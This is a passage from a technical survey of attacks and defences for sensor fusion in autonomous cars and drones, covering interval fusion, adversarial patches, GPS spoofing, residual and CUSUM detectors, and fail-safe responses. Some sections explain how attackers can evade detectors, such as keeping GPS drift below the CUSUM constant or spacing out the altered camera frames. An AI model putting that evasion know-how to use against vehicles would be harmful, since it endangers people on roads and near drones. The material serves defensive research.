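Marzullo's output can also change abruptly. Suppose a false LiDAR interval runs from 43 to 44 metres, and the upper end of the camera's interval moves from 43.01 to 42.99. The camera and LiDAR intervals no longer overlap, and the upper end of the output drops from 43.01 to 42 metres. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, which avoids such jumps.

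A bigger difficulty in a car is getting trustworthy intervals. A wheel sensor has a manufacturer's specification, but a neural network that estimates distance from an image has no guaranteed maximum error, even without an attack. The sensors must also measure the same quantity. A small drone that relies on GPS alone for its horizontal position has n = 1, so fusion can't protect that measurement for any choice of f.

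### Attackers who avoid being flagged

Marzullo's model covers sensors that fail, but not sensors controlled by an attacker. In *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016) studied an attacker who controls fewer than half of the sensors and knows the fusion algorithm. The attacker tries to make the output interval as wide as possible, so that the vehicle appears to be in danger, without getting any sensor flagged. Each false interval must therefore overlap the output.

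In the van example, the effect of an attack depends on which sensor the attacker controls. An attacker who controls the camera can't widen the output beyond its normal range of 40 to 42 metres, because the radar and LiDAR intervals both lie inside that range. With control of the LiDAR, the attacker can place its interval at 43 to 44 metres, where it overlaps the camera's. This doubles the width of the output, to 40 to 44 metres, and the software flags nothing. The output still contains the true distance.

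Ivanov and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Taking over the least precise sensors makes the worst case no worse than without an attack, whereas taking over the most precise ones can produce the worst result possible for that number of compromised sensors. Even then, the output is never wider than the two widest correct intervals combined. They conclude that designers should protect the most precise sensors first.

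They also considered the order in which sensors report. In many vehicles, sensors take turns broadcasting over a shared data line, so an attacker whose sensor reports last can see all the other readings before choosing a false one. If the most precise sensors report first, an attacker who controls one of them must choose a false reading before seeing those of the less precise sensors. For sensors with intervals 5, 11 and 17 units wide, one of them under attack, the output averaged 10.8 units wide in this order and 13.6 in the reverse order. The reverse order sometimes gives a narrower output, but its average was never narrower in the systems they analysed. Combining each sensor's new interval with its earlier ones reduced the average width from 10.8 units to 8.6.

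The researchers tested the method on the LandShark, an unmanned ground robot that can estimate its speed from two wheel sensors, GPS and a camera. In a simulated convoy travelling at 10 miles per hour, the software raised an alarm if the output included speeds above 10.5 or below 9.5. The robots never left that range, so every alarm was false. No false alarms occurred when the most precise sensors reported first. In the reverse order, 15% of runs produced a false alarm for high speed and 17% for low speed. Using earlier readings reduced both figures to about 3%. In an experiment on the real robot with three sensors, changing the order reduced the average width of the output from 0.65 to 0.40 metres per second.

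A roadside attacker cannot read a car's internal data line, so the reporting order matters less against the taxi's attacker than against someone who has already broken into a sensor. The advice to protect precise sensors applies to both. In the experiment, Ivanov and colleagues had no specification for the GPS and the camera, so they drove the robot in the open and based the trustworthy intervals on the largest errors they recorded, but later errors could be larger.

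### Camera damage in camera-radar models

Learned fusion models, which merge features and have no fixed f, offer no comparable guarantee. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well five of these models perform when one sensor delivers bad data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to every point in the image.

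The researchers used recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They applied eight disturbances to images from the front camera: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. Motion blur is a realistic threat because earlier work had shown that sound can disturb a camera's stabilisation system. Three further disturbances falsified distances in the radar data, added ghost points or removed genuine points.

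The table shows results at the strongest settings. The score for object detection is average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for depth is the average error, so lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Clean, camera tests | Gaussian blur | Vertical motion blur | Clean, radar tests | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Precision | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
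| CRN | Precision | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.559 |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | 0.831 | 1.910 | 2.282 | 0.884 | 1.069 | 0.920 |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.037 | 10.533 | 10.421 | 2.037 | 2.307 | 2.091 |
| DORN | Depth error | 2.384 | 4.68 | 10.325 | 2.258 | 2.637 | 2.307 |

The paper gives different clean scores for most models in the two sets of tests without explaining why, so comparisons are safest within each set. It also lists two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the lower clean error.

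Gaussian blur lowered the precision of both object-detection models by about 25%, while radar distances wrong by 200% lowered RADIANT's by 4% and CRN's by 8%. Blur affected the depth models more, roughly doubling DORN's error and multiplying Cam&mmWave's by five, but no radar disturbance raised any model's error by more than about 21%. A few ghost points slightly improved object detection, with CRN rising from 0.575 to 0.582, which suggests that these models depend little on the radar.

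Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use their sensors. An image has detailed information at every pixel, while radar supplies only a few scattered points. In the object-detecting models, the camera typically proposes objects first, and the software keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. Learned confidence weights then reduce the influence of doubtful points. Together, these features limit the damage from false radar data, mostly because the models can work without radar, but they also leave the radar little ability to correct a false image.

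Moderate blur reduced RADIANT's precision nearly as much as strong blur. Precision fell to 0.277 at the middle setting for Gaussian blur and to 0.272 at the strongest, and it fell no further than about 0.27 under almost every camera disturbance. This may be because nuScenes cars have six cameras and the researchers disturbed only the front one. If so, precision fell by more than 25% within the front camera's view, which covers the road ahead.

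The paper's text reports that the weakest vertical motion blur increased depth estimation error by 251%, but that figure is only for Cam&mmWave. The error rose by 48% in RC-PDA and by 104% in DORN.

The study attacked one sensor at a time and didn't optimise any disturbance against the models. Its camera results therefore show what crude interference can do, and a capable attacker would probably achieve more. The radar results are weaker evidence of safety because they measure average performance over whole scenes. An attacker wants to make a false object appear in the car's lane or a particular vehicle disappear, and 70% of all radar points is a poor substitute for the points on that vehicle.

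To measure how sensor faults affect driving, Tian and colleagues ran Apollo through the same simulated drives with and without a fault. They modelled 16 camera faults, such as raindrops or a cracked lens, and eight LiDAR faults, such as a shifted mounting or interference from other cars' lasers. They counted a fault only if the car drove safely without it but, with it, collided, obstructed someone, broke a traffic rule or failed to arrive. They found such violations and reproduced more than 60% of them with a real car. Late fusion therefore did not fully protect Apollo even from accidental faults, mostly in one sensor at a time.

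### Attacks designed for fused models

Cheng and colleagues optimised adversarial patches against six models that fuse cameras with LiDAR, altering only the camera image. This was a demanding test of the attack, because these models get most of their accuracy from LiDAR and, by the usual argument for fusion, should withstand the loss of the camera.

All six fusion models failed, although their LiDAR data was genuine and still showed the target object. When the patch was on that object, its average confidence score across these models and a seventh that uses only cameras fell from 0.728 to 0.156. In two of the models, even a patch on the road or on a wall hid nearby objects, reducing average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a fused model is only as secure as its most vulnerable sensor.

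The models failed in different ways, which is useful to know when choosing between them. A conventional patch on the road did not affect DeepInteraction, but it made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects. Cheng and colleagues call models like BEVFusion-PKU globally sensitive, because image areas far from an object can affect whether the model detects it. If a model is sensitive only around objects, the attacker has to reach the object. The researchers focused on models that merge data or features, so their results don't apply directly to late fusion like Apollo's.

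Comparing finished results can also fail, because the overlap test in the camera image compares only directions. Two objects at different distances in the same direction can look alike, so attackers can use false laser returns that remain consistent with the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that one such attack succeeded against all eight perception algorithms tested, some using LiDAR alone and some fusing it with a camera. It also describes a single physical object that misleads camera, LiDAR and radar together, which makes f equal to n in Marzullo's terms.

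Khan and colleagues simulated another attack on two sensors, the camera and LiDAR. They pasted a pedestrian's image into recorded street scenes and added a matching cluster of laser points at the same place. The fusion model detected this phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away.

This is thin evidence about real attacks. Khan and colleagues edited the recordings and built no laser or spoofer. They list several physical obstacles they left out, including the infrared-blocking filters in car cameras and the precise timing that false laser returns require. They also report one representative scene instead of a success rate. The network they used, PointPillars, in its original form detects objects from LiDAR data, as they note, so the pasted image may have contributed little. The simulation does make it plausible that a model trained to rely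 on agreement between sensors will accept false data that agrees.

Their survey helps explain why better evidence is so scarce. Of 48 papers on attacks against perception, only seven dealt with fusion, and several of those manipulated only one sensor. Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend adding fusion without testing whether it would have stopped their attack.

### Weighting sensors by reliability

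A fusion model might resist false data better if it could reduce a sensor's influence as soon as that sensor became unreliable. Zhou and colleagues outline such a design for cameras and radar. It estimates the uncertainty of each sensor and measures how far the two disagree, for example about the distance to an object:

$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here d is the distance estimated by the camera (c) or the radar (r), σ is its uncertainty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A small network turns the uncertainties and the disagreement into two weights that add up to 1, and the model multiplies each sensor's features by its weight before merging them. The weights can also vary across the scene, so that a distortion in one corner of the image doesn't make the model discard the rest. If a sensor becomes useless, the system switches to a separate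 path that relies mainly on the other sensor.

In the van example, using half the width of each interval as the uncertainty gives 3 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar. With the camera shifted to 63 metres and the radar still at 41, e is 22 divided by 4, or 5.5. This clearly indicates a problem, but not which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. The same disagreement could also trigger an alarm. If both sensors give false readings, at 63 and 62 metres, e is only 0.25 and the weights would not change.

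Zhou and colleagues have proposed this but not tested it. They acknowledge that a sensor under attack may report false data with high confidence. An adaptive attacker would try to cause this, since the network that sets the weights is another model that can be fooled. Switching to the radar also assumes that the radar path can drive the car, but their measurements show that current models rely heavily on the camera.

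*Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* gives some theoretical support for the idea. It analyses attacks on one input of a multi-input model and finds that robustness depends on how reliably the model integrates its inputs and on the margin of each input, meaning how far its features lie from the point where the decision would change. A defence therefore needs both better weighting and a robust encoder for each sensor. Adversarial training is one way to make an encoder robust.

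### Certified fusion

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can reduce performance below a calculated level. *MMCert* (2024) provides such a defence for models with several kinds of input, such as a colour image and a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. The method draws many small random samples of pixels from both images, runs the model on each sample, and combines the predictions.

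This works because if an attacker changes only a few pixels, most samples will contain none of them. As a simplified example, suppose each sample contains 1% of the pixels of each image, and the attacker has changed 20 pixels in each. The chance that a sample contains none of these 40 pixels is about 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so the attacker can influence at most about 33% of the votes. Switching all of those votes from the correct answer to one rival would reduce its lead by about 66 percentage points. If the lead was larger than that before the attack, the correct answer still wins, whatever the new pixel values are.

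The guarantee is a lower bound on performance when the attacker changes at most r₁ pixels in the colour image and r₂ in the depth image. *MMCert* tested the defence on road segmentation, which means marking the parts of an image that are road, using 231 training and 58 test examples. The defence outperformed randomised ablation, a certified defence for single-input models that the researchers extended to handle several inputs.

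However, the guarantee assumes strict limits on the attacker. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes 2,500 pixels, so practically every 1% sample would include some of them. To keep 67% of the samples clean, each could contain only about 160 pixels from an image of a million, which is very little information for recognising a road. The blur in the camera-radar study changes nearly every pixel, so the guarantee does not cover it. *MMCert* leaves attacks that do more than change a limited number of elements to future research.

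Interval fusion allows a compromised sensor to report anything but requires enough of the other sensors to be entirely correct, whereas MMCert allows the attacker to slightly alter the data from every sensor. An attacker who puts a large patch on a van and also forges the laser returns from it may exceed what either method tolerates.

*COMMIT* certifies fusion models in autonomous vehicles against the rotation and shifting of objects. Such a certificate could cover a car at an unusual angle, but not fake laser returns that make a car appear where there is none. The paper uses certification because adaptive attacks had already defeated several defences that were supported only by test results.

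## Detecting an attack and cleaning the input

Fusion can override a false reading only if enough other sensors measure the same thing. An attack detector can work with a single sensor by comparing its readings with values predicted from the vehicle's movement or earlier data. Other defences try to remove the manipulation from the camera image before the object detector processes it.

### Residual tests

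A small drone often has only GPS for its horizontal position, but it can predict that position from its own movement. Between GPS readings, its Kalman filter adds up the accelerations measured by the IMU. When a reading arrives, the filter computes the residual:

$$y = z - H\hat{x}$$

Here z is the position that GPS reports, x̂ is the predicted state (position and velocity), and H selects the position from that state. Many papers call the residual the innovation.

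A residual of three metres is ordinary if predictions usually miss by two metres and alarming if they usually miss by 20 centimetres. The test therefore uses the normalised square:

$$D = y^{T} S^{-1} y, \qquad S = HPH^{T} + R$$

P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the expected error of the sensor, so S describes how large residuals normally are. In one dimension, D is the squared residual divided by its normal variance, and it averages 1 when nothing is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, D follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can look up τ for any false alarm rate. For a rate of 0.1% in one dimension, τ is 10.8.

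Suppose residuals normally have a standard deviation of two metres. The detector then reacts to any residual above 6.6 metres, so a spoofer who suddenly moves the position by 50 metres triggers it at once. A gradual shift is harder to catch because each GPS reading pulls the filter's estimate part of the way towards the false position, so the next prediction starts from the wrong place and the residual stays small. If the spoofer keeps the residual around three metres, the detector reacts only about once in 27 readings.

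Accumulating the residuals catches this kind of drift. The usual method, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + D_k - b)$$

The constant b is somewhat larger than the normal average of D, so the total keeps falling back to zero in normal flight. With b = 2, it falls by an average of 1 per reading whenever it is above zero. Under the three-metre attack, D averages 3.25 and the total rises by an average of 1.25 per reading. With a threshold of 20, the alarm sounds after about 16 readings, or about three seconds at five readings a second.

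An attacker who knows b can stay below it. In this example, a constant residual just under two metres keeps the average of D below 2, so the total doesn't build up. If the filter corrects a tenth of the residual at each reading, the estimate moves by almost 0.2 metres per reading, or nearly 60 metres in a minute. Accumulation limits how fast the attacker can move the drone, but not how far. Lowering b tightens the limit but causes more false alarms.

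### VisionGuard

A residual test on a car's movement can also reveal attacks on its cameras and LiDAR. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionGuard*, start from the observation that adversarial patches and objects work only intermittently as a car approaches them. They reviewed published videos of nine attacks and found none that worked continuously. If the object detector sees a stop sign, loses it and sees it again, the car brakes unevenly. VisionGuard looks for this unevenness as follows:

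1. A Kalman filter combines GPS and IMU readings into an estimate of the car's current motion.
2. A statistical model for time series, called ARIMA, predicts that motion in two ways. One prediction looks one step ahead using every fifth frame of the last 25, and the other looks five steps ahead using only the last five frames.
3. If the measured motion differs too much from both predictions, VisionGuard enters a warning state, typically for 50 steps.
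4. During the warning, it adds up the differences. If the total passes a threshold, it declares an attack. Otherwise it resets the total to zero.

The warning period is necessary because cars also brake suddenly for red lights and pedestrians.

VisionGuard detected every attack in the main simulated tests, including runs in rain, fog and twilight. It needed 3.1 milliseconds of computation per frame, compared with 117 for a certified patch defence and 32 for PercepGuard, which checks how objects move. However, reaching a decision took much longer. In one test, at ten frames a second, the car drove for three seconds between the warning at frame 35 and the alarm at frame 65.

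The researchers also drove a small ground vehicle towards printed stop signs on a closed campus road, starting ten metres away at five metres per second. VisionGuard detected the manipulated sign in all 30 runs and raised the alarm at frame 40 of a 30-frames-per-second video. At constant speed, the vehicle would have had about 3.3 metres left, enough to stop from that speed but not from a much higher one. Genuine signs on the right side of the road caused false alarms in one in 30 runs (3.3%). At that rate, a taxi that passes 100 stop signs a day would have about three false alarms daily, though a single false alarm is a weak basis for an estimate.

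Han and colleagues support their starting point with a proof that the chance of fooling every frame shrinks exponentially as the number of frames grows. The proof multiplies the chances for individual frames as if they were independent, but a patch that works at 20 metres will probably still work at 19.5. An attack also doesn't have to fool every frame. Zhang and colleagues point out that a car's object tracker can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one by filling in the frames where the attack fails. This could also smooth out the uneven braking.

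VisionGuard has a more basic limitation, because it detects an attack only by its effect on the car's movement. If a patch hides a stop sign completely, the car continues at a steady speed, as it would on a road without a sign, so VisionGuard does not detect the attack. Han and colleagues reply that no known technique makes a physical attack that reliable. They exclude projected and moving attacks and assume that GPS and the IMU are trustworthy.

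### PhyScout

*PhyScout* (2024) instead trusts the camera image and uses it to check the reported position and the list of detected objects. Xu, Deng and colleagues wanted to reproduce the way a human driver notices that something is wrong. For example, a driver whose navigation screen jumps to another street can see that the surroundings haven't changed.

The software finds keypoints, distinctive spots such as corners and edges, in successive camera frames. It calculates their positions in three dimensions from how they shift between frames. It then uses the car's reported movement to predict where each keypoint should appear in the next image, and measures the average error. It also measures the error separately for the keypoints inside each detected object's box.

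Xu and colleagues tested this in CARLA, with Apollo driving the car. Each attack has its own rule:

| Simulated attack | Sign of an attack | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported position jumps | Position changes abruptly, but the image does not | Position change above 20 | 60 |
| Reported position drifts | Keypoints are not where the reported position implies | Keypoint error above 40 | 132 |
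| Phantom obstacle | Keypoints do not fit the object's reported distance | Keypoint error above 10 | Above 10 |
| Hidden obstacle | Box disappears, but its keypoints remain | Keypoint error below 10 | Far below 10 |
| Car labelled as a bird | Label changes, but the keypoints remain | Keypoint error below 10 | Far below 10 |

The detector recognised all five attacks in under 100 milliseconds without a graphics card. These results show that the rules work when the camera image is genuine. Xu and colleagues carried out the attacks by changing messages inside Apollo, so the images never contained a patch or a projection. They acknowledge that a real adversarial object could alter the keypoints. They also chose the thresholds after watching how the errors changed in normal and attacked runs, so these might suit new roads less well. The simulated drift was 0.2 units per frame, which is fast for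 a careful spoofer.

The rule for hidden obstacles is likely to cause false alarms. It applies whenever a box disappears while the object's keypoints remain, which also happens when a detector briefly misses a car for ordinary reasons.

VisionGuard and PhyScout could compensate for some of each other's weaknesses, since one assumes that the position sensors are reliable and the other assumes that the camera is. But an attacker who manipulates both kinds of sensor violates both assumptions.

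### AD²

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for end-to-end driving models, which may not provide the boxes and labels that many other detectors need. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments 0.05 seconds apart. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention module compares the three views, and another compares the two moments. The detector then outputs one of four labels: normal, blur caused by sound, false objects added to the image, or coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference.

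The researchers first measured what these attacks do to two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated route of 1,130 metres. Both models also use LiDAR, which the attacks did not alter. Continuous blur reduced Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only every eleventh frame still reduced Transfuser's score to 36. The other two attacks had erratic effects. Moderate interference in every fourth frame did not lower Transfuser's score, but the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced it to 21.6. Because the test used only one short route, a single collision or running one red light can change the score a lot.

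AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet, an earlier detector that reached 98.1% accuracy with about 20 times as many parameters. However, the test attacks were of the same three types as the training attacks, and both sets came from the same simulator, so AD² may miss an attack it hasn't trained on. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that look for anything unusual without learning particular attacks. These recognised the blur but could hardly tell the false objects and stripes from normal images.

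The attackers in these tests did not know about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting to it would be difficult because it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument is reasonable for the blur and the stripes, but it doesn't apply to the false objects, which the attacker adds by altering the image data directly.

### Other consistency checks

PercepGuard, introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car* in 2023, checks whether an object moves the way its label suggests. If the object detector labels a car as a person, the object's speed and path reveal the mistake. PercepGuard also considers the speed of the car carrying the camera, so an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, has to fake a label and path that match. It caught 99% of adaptive attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. This is stronger evidence than a perfect score against attackers who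 don't know about the defence.

Checks that use boxes and labels depend on the perception software they are meant to protect. *ADoPT* (2023) avoids this dependence in LiDAR by comparing raw laser points over time. It points out that perception software can lose information about small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists, which matter most for safety. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own consistency checks held up against adaptive attacks and worked in real driving tests.

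### Finding and removing a patch

Some defences locate an adversarial patch and delete it, so that the object detector receives an image without it. Segment and Complete, which Liu, Levine and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in three steps:

1. A network called a segmenter marks every pixel that it believes belongs to a patch. Its training includes patches designed to fool the segmenter itself.
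2. A completion step expands the marked pixels to a full patch shape, such as a square, because the segmenter may have missed some of them.
3. The software blanks out the completed area and passes the image on.

With the completion step, the software is guaranteed to remove the whole patch if the patch has the expected shape and the segmenter's marking differs from it by no more than a set number of pixels. The segmenter is not guaranteed to be that accurate.

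Jedi, from 2023, looks for areas with high entropy, where pixel values are varied and hard to predict. Adversarial patches tend to have high entropy because attackers pack a lot of misleading detail into a small area. A second network turns the scattered high-entropy spots into a complete outline, and the software fills the area using the surrounding image. Jedi requires no information about the object detector, so developers can add it to an existing system without retraining.

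In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Segment and Complete (SAC) and Jedi both helped against ordinary patches but hardly at all against adversarial clothing. Deleting a pattern that covers a person also deletes the evidence that the person is there. Even removing an ordinary patch can leave a hole in a part of the image that the software needs.

Removing suspected patches can also damage clean images. Jedi slightly lowered the score on unaltered photographs in that comparison, perhaps because foliage, gravel and printed advertisements also have high entropy. An adaptive attacker can exploit the way a defense searches for patches, for example by designing a smoother patch to get past Jedi, but this constraint gives the attacker less freedom to fool the object detector.

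### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification rebuilds the whole image without first looking for a patch. Nie and colleagues proposed doing this with diffusion models in 2022. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images, and it is the technology behind many image generators. The defence first adds noise to the camera image x:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;n$$

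Here n is random noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases, so a higher t means more noise and less of the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, producing an image like those in its training data. The object detector or classifier processes only this rebuilt image.

This works against small perturbations because the added noise drowns them out, while large shapes such as vehicles remain recognisable. The amount of noise is difficult to choose because too little leaves the perturbation intact, and too much erases real details, which the diffusion model may replace with plausible but wrong ones. Patches are harder to remove than faint perturbations, and noise strong enough to destroy a patch might also erase a distant pedestrian.

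Purification is also slow because the diffusion model must process the image many times. At 10 milliseconds per pass, 100 passes would take a second. In that time, a camera running at 20 frames per second would record 20 new images, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 20 metres. Newer diffusion models need far fewer passes, which makes purification more practical.

The random noise initially made purification look stronger than it was. An attacker has to compute how each pixel affects the final answer through the noise and all the cleaning steps, and early tests only approximated this. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that attacks using better calculations, averaged over many random draws, broke these defences considerably more often. Reliably detecting altered inputs is also closely related, in theory, to classifying them correctly, so neither detection nor purification easily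 avoids the difficulty of robust training.

### What a false alarm rate means in traffic

A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would raise 72 false alarms an hour. If a car met one real attack in 1,000 hours of driving, the detector would raise 72,000 false alarms for each real attack. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be more dangerous than one without a detector.

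Test sets in this field are usually too small to rule out frequent false alarms. AD² raised none on 1,780 normal samples. If those samples are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to require three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames are independent, the chance of three together is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and a false alarm would occur about once in 14,000 hours. But three frames take 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3 metres.

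But errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because low sun or a wet lens affects many frames in a row. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but a wrongly flagged frame is followed by another 90% of the time. The 72 flagged frames per hour now come in about seven groups, averaging ten frames each. Four in five of these groups last at least three frames, so the rule still leaves nearly six false alarms an hour. Designers have to measure how errors cluster in real driving, since the per-frame rate alone doesn't determine how well the rule works.

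The rule also lets attackers avoid detection by spacing out the frames they alter. Blurring every eleventh frame reduced Transfuser's driving score by almost two thirds, yet it never produces three flagged frames in a row. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, 2023) adds a majority vote over successive frames to an earlier detector also called VisionGuard, but that vote would miss this attack as well. Counting flagged frames over a longer period, such as two seconds, would catch it, though the car would travel 40 metres in that time. A perfect detector would flag three or four of the 40 frames in those two seconds, while independent errors at the 0.1% rate would average 0.04.

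Han and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the length of their warning period. In an urban setting, they detected 95% of attacks with 80 steps and all of them with 100, with no false alarms in 20 normal runs. At 120 steps, false alarms occurred in 10% of the normal runs.

### A drone attack that passes the residual test

A detector can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, studied how much harm false GPS signals could do when they were small enough to pass a residual test. The simulated drone used a Kalman filter to estimate its position and velocity. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then set the drone's velocity based on that estimate, the direction of the goal, and the position and speed of the nearest obstacle.

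**How far the estimate can be wrong.** Panda first derived a limit on the error e that remains after each GPS correction. In the long run:

$$\|e\| \le \frac{\bar{\gamma}\,\Gamma_L\,\bar{w} + \bar{K}\,\bar{d}}{1-\rho}$$

- w̄ is the largest error that one prediction step can add, and Γ is the factor by which such errors can build up over the L steps between GPS readings.
- γ̄ limits how much of the prediction error remains after a correction.
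- K̄ is the largest weight the filter gives to a GPS reading, and d̄ is the largest GPS disturbance, including both noise and spoofing.
- ρ limits the share of the old error that survives a full cycle of prediction and correction. It must be below 1.

The numerator is the most error that one cycle can add. If that is 0.5 metres and ρ is 0.8, the error can't settle above 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 metres. A similar formula limits the residual, and Panda set the test's threshold by calculating that limit for the case with no attack. The calculation uses the structure of the filter and limits on its errors, but doesn't need a full model of how the drone flies. Attackers can learn that structure from open-source autopilots. The formula doesn't protect against slow drift, because d̄ is the total false shift and the limit grows with it.

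**Why a small error can still do harm.** The effect of a false GPS reading on the policy's action is approximately

$$\Delta a \approx J\,G\,K\,\delta$$

where δ is the false shift. K describes how the shift changes the position estimate, G how the estimate changes the policy's input, and J how that input changes the action. Panda proved that if such a change in action affects the expected reward, and normal residuals lie strictly within the threshold, some small shift will lower the reward and still pass the test. The result is mathematically unsurprising, since any usable test leaves some slack, and the guaranteed harm might be tiny. Panda therefore searched for attacks to find out how large it could be.

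Each candidate attack in the search was a rule that calculated the false shift from the current flight data, up to a maximum size. Over repeated simulated flights, Panda measured how much reward the drone lost and what share of GPS readings the residual test rejected. Flying every candidate would have taken too long, so Panda used multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts both results for untried candidates, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Panda then tried the candidates most likely to improve the set of best compromises, meaning attacks for which no other was both more harmful and harder to detect. Panda flew the most promising candidates again to remove those that had done well by luck.

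Of two other search methods used for comparison, MAP-Elites covered a slightly wider range of compromises, but its most harmful attacks were also easier to detect. The Bayesian search concentrated on attacks for which the test rejected about 5% of readings, which Panda treats as nominal. At five readings a second, that is one rejection every four seconds. A drone can't treat every rejection as an attack, so these attacks could go unnoticed among ordinary rejections.

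**The trade-off.** With simple wave-shaped attacks, greater harm generally meant more rejected readings. The optimised attacks largely escaped this trade-off:

| Attack | Missions completed | Detection from residuals (AUROC) | Flights flagged by recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | – |
| Additive shift | 45% | Fairly low | 30–40% |
| Wave designed for impact | 59% | Nearly 1.0 | Nearly 100% |
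| Wave directed away from the goal | 67% | Nearly 1.0 | – |
| Two optimised attacks | 28–29% | 0.50–0.56 | 10–15% |

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives an attacked stretch of flight a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It covers all possible thresholds, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. The optimised attacks raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. Although they were optimised using only the residual test, they also evaded CUSUM and a neural network that monitored the residuals. The recurrent networks in the last column, which had learned what normal flights look like, monitored the drone's estimated movement instead and did little better.

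The study tested one navigation policy in simulated flights. The attacker needed a copy of the policy and the filter for the search, and current flight data during the attack. A spoofer on the ground would usually have less, so the study is close to a worst case. It still shows that a drone can crash even when its detector works correctly.

### Designing the detector for the policy it protects

A residual test measures how unusual a GPS reading is, but the danger depends on how the policy responds to it. A one-metre position error is harmless in open sky but can cause a collision when the drone is passing an obstacle with one metre to spare. A threshold based only on normal sensor noise is the same in both situations, and an attacker who knows the policy can wait to shift the GPS position until the error would be dangerous.

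Designers could instead start by measuring how much position error the policy tolerates in different situations, then check whether the detector catches larger errors before the drone hits something. Where it doesn't, they could make the drone keep more distance from obstacles, make the detector's test stricter near them, or train the policy to react less strongly to small changes in its input. This robust training would reduce the harm from errors that the detector misses. Panda did not test a robustly trained policy, so it is unknown how much this would help against the optimised attacks.

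Panda also suggests monitoring the policy's predictions. Averaged over a whole flight, the temporal-difference errors were clearly more negative under the optimised attacks, meaning that flights went worse than the critic predicted. But individual steps looked much the same in normal and attacked flights, and an average over the whole flight comes too late to prevent a crash. The calculation also uses the drone's true distance from obstacles, which may not be available during an attack.

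## Keeping control after an attack is detected

After an alarm, the vehicle is still moving and at least one of its sensors may be unreliable. It can stop or land, ignore the suspect sensor, replace that sensor's readings with predictions, or switch to another controller. Each response is unsafe in some situations.

### Responses to an alarm

Many drones already land automatically when their hardware fails, and designers could use an attack alarm to trigger the same response. Dash and Pattabiraman warn in their 2025 tutorial, *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, that the drone may come down in a dangerous place, such as in water, on a road or in a crowd. Landing also helps an attacker who wants to capture the drone. A car that stops in a motorway lane risks a collision from behind.

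Ignoring the suspect sensor works if another sensor measures the same quantity. Spares of the same type help little, because a sound that disturbs one of a drone's three gyroscopes can disturb all three. The software also has to identify the attacked sensor correctly, since ignoring a working sensor gives the attacked one more influence.

A model of the drone can replace the missing readings for a while by predicting how the drone should move in response to its motor commands, but small errors in the model add up. If the model leaves out wind that accelerates the drone by 0.1 metres per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by 5 metres after 10 seconds and 45 metres after 30.

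Switching controllers helps when the usual controller makes the attack worse. Most drones use PID controllers, which calculate each command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. When a false reading makes the drone appear to be off course, a PID controller corrects for an error that doesn't exist and steers the drone off course. A backup controller can depend less on sensor readings, but it may fly less precisely, so a false alarm can worsen the flight of a drone that isn't under attack.

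### Software sensors and PID-Piper

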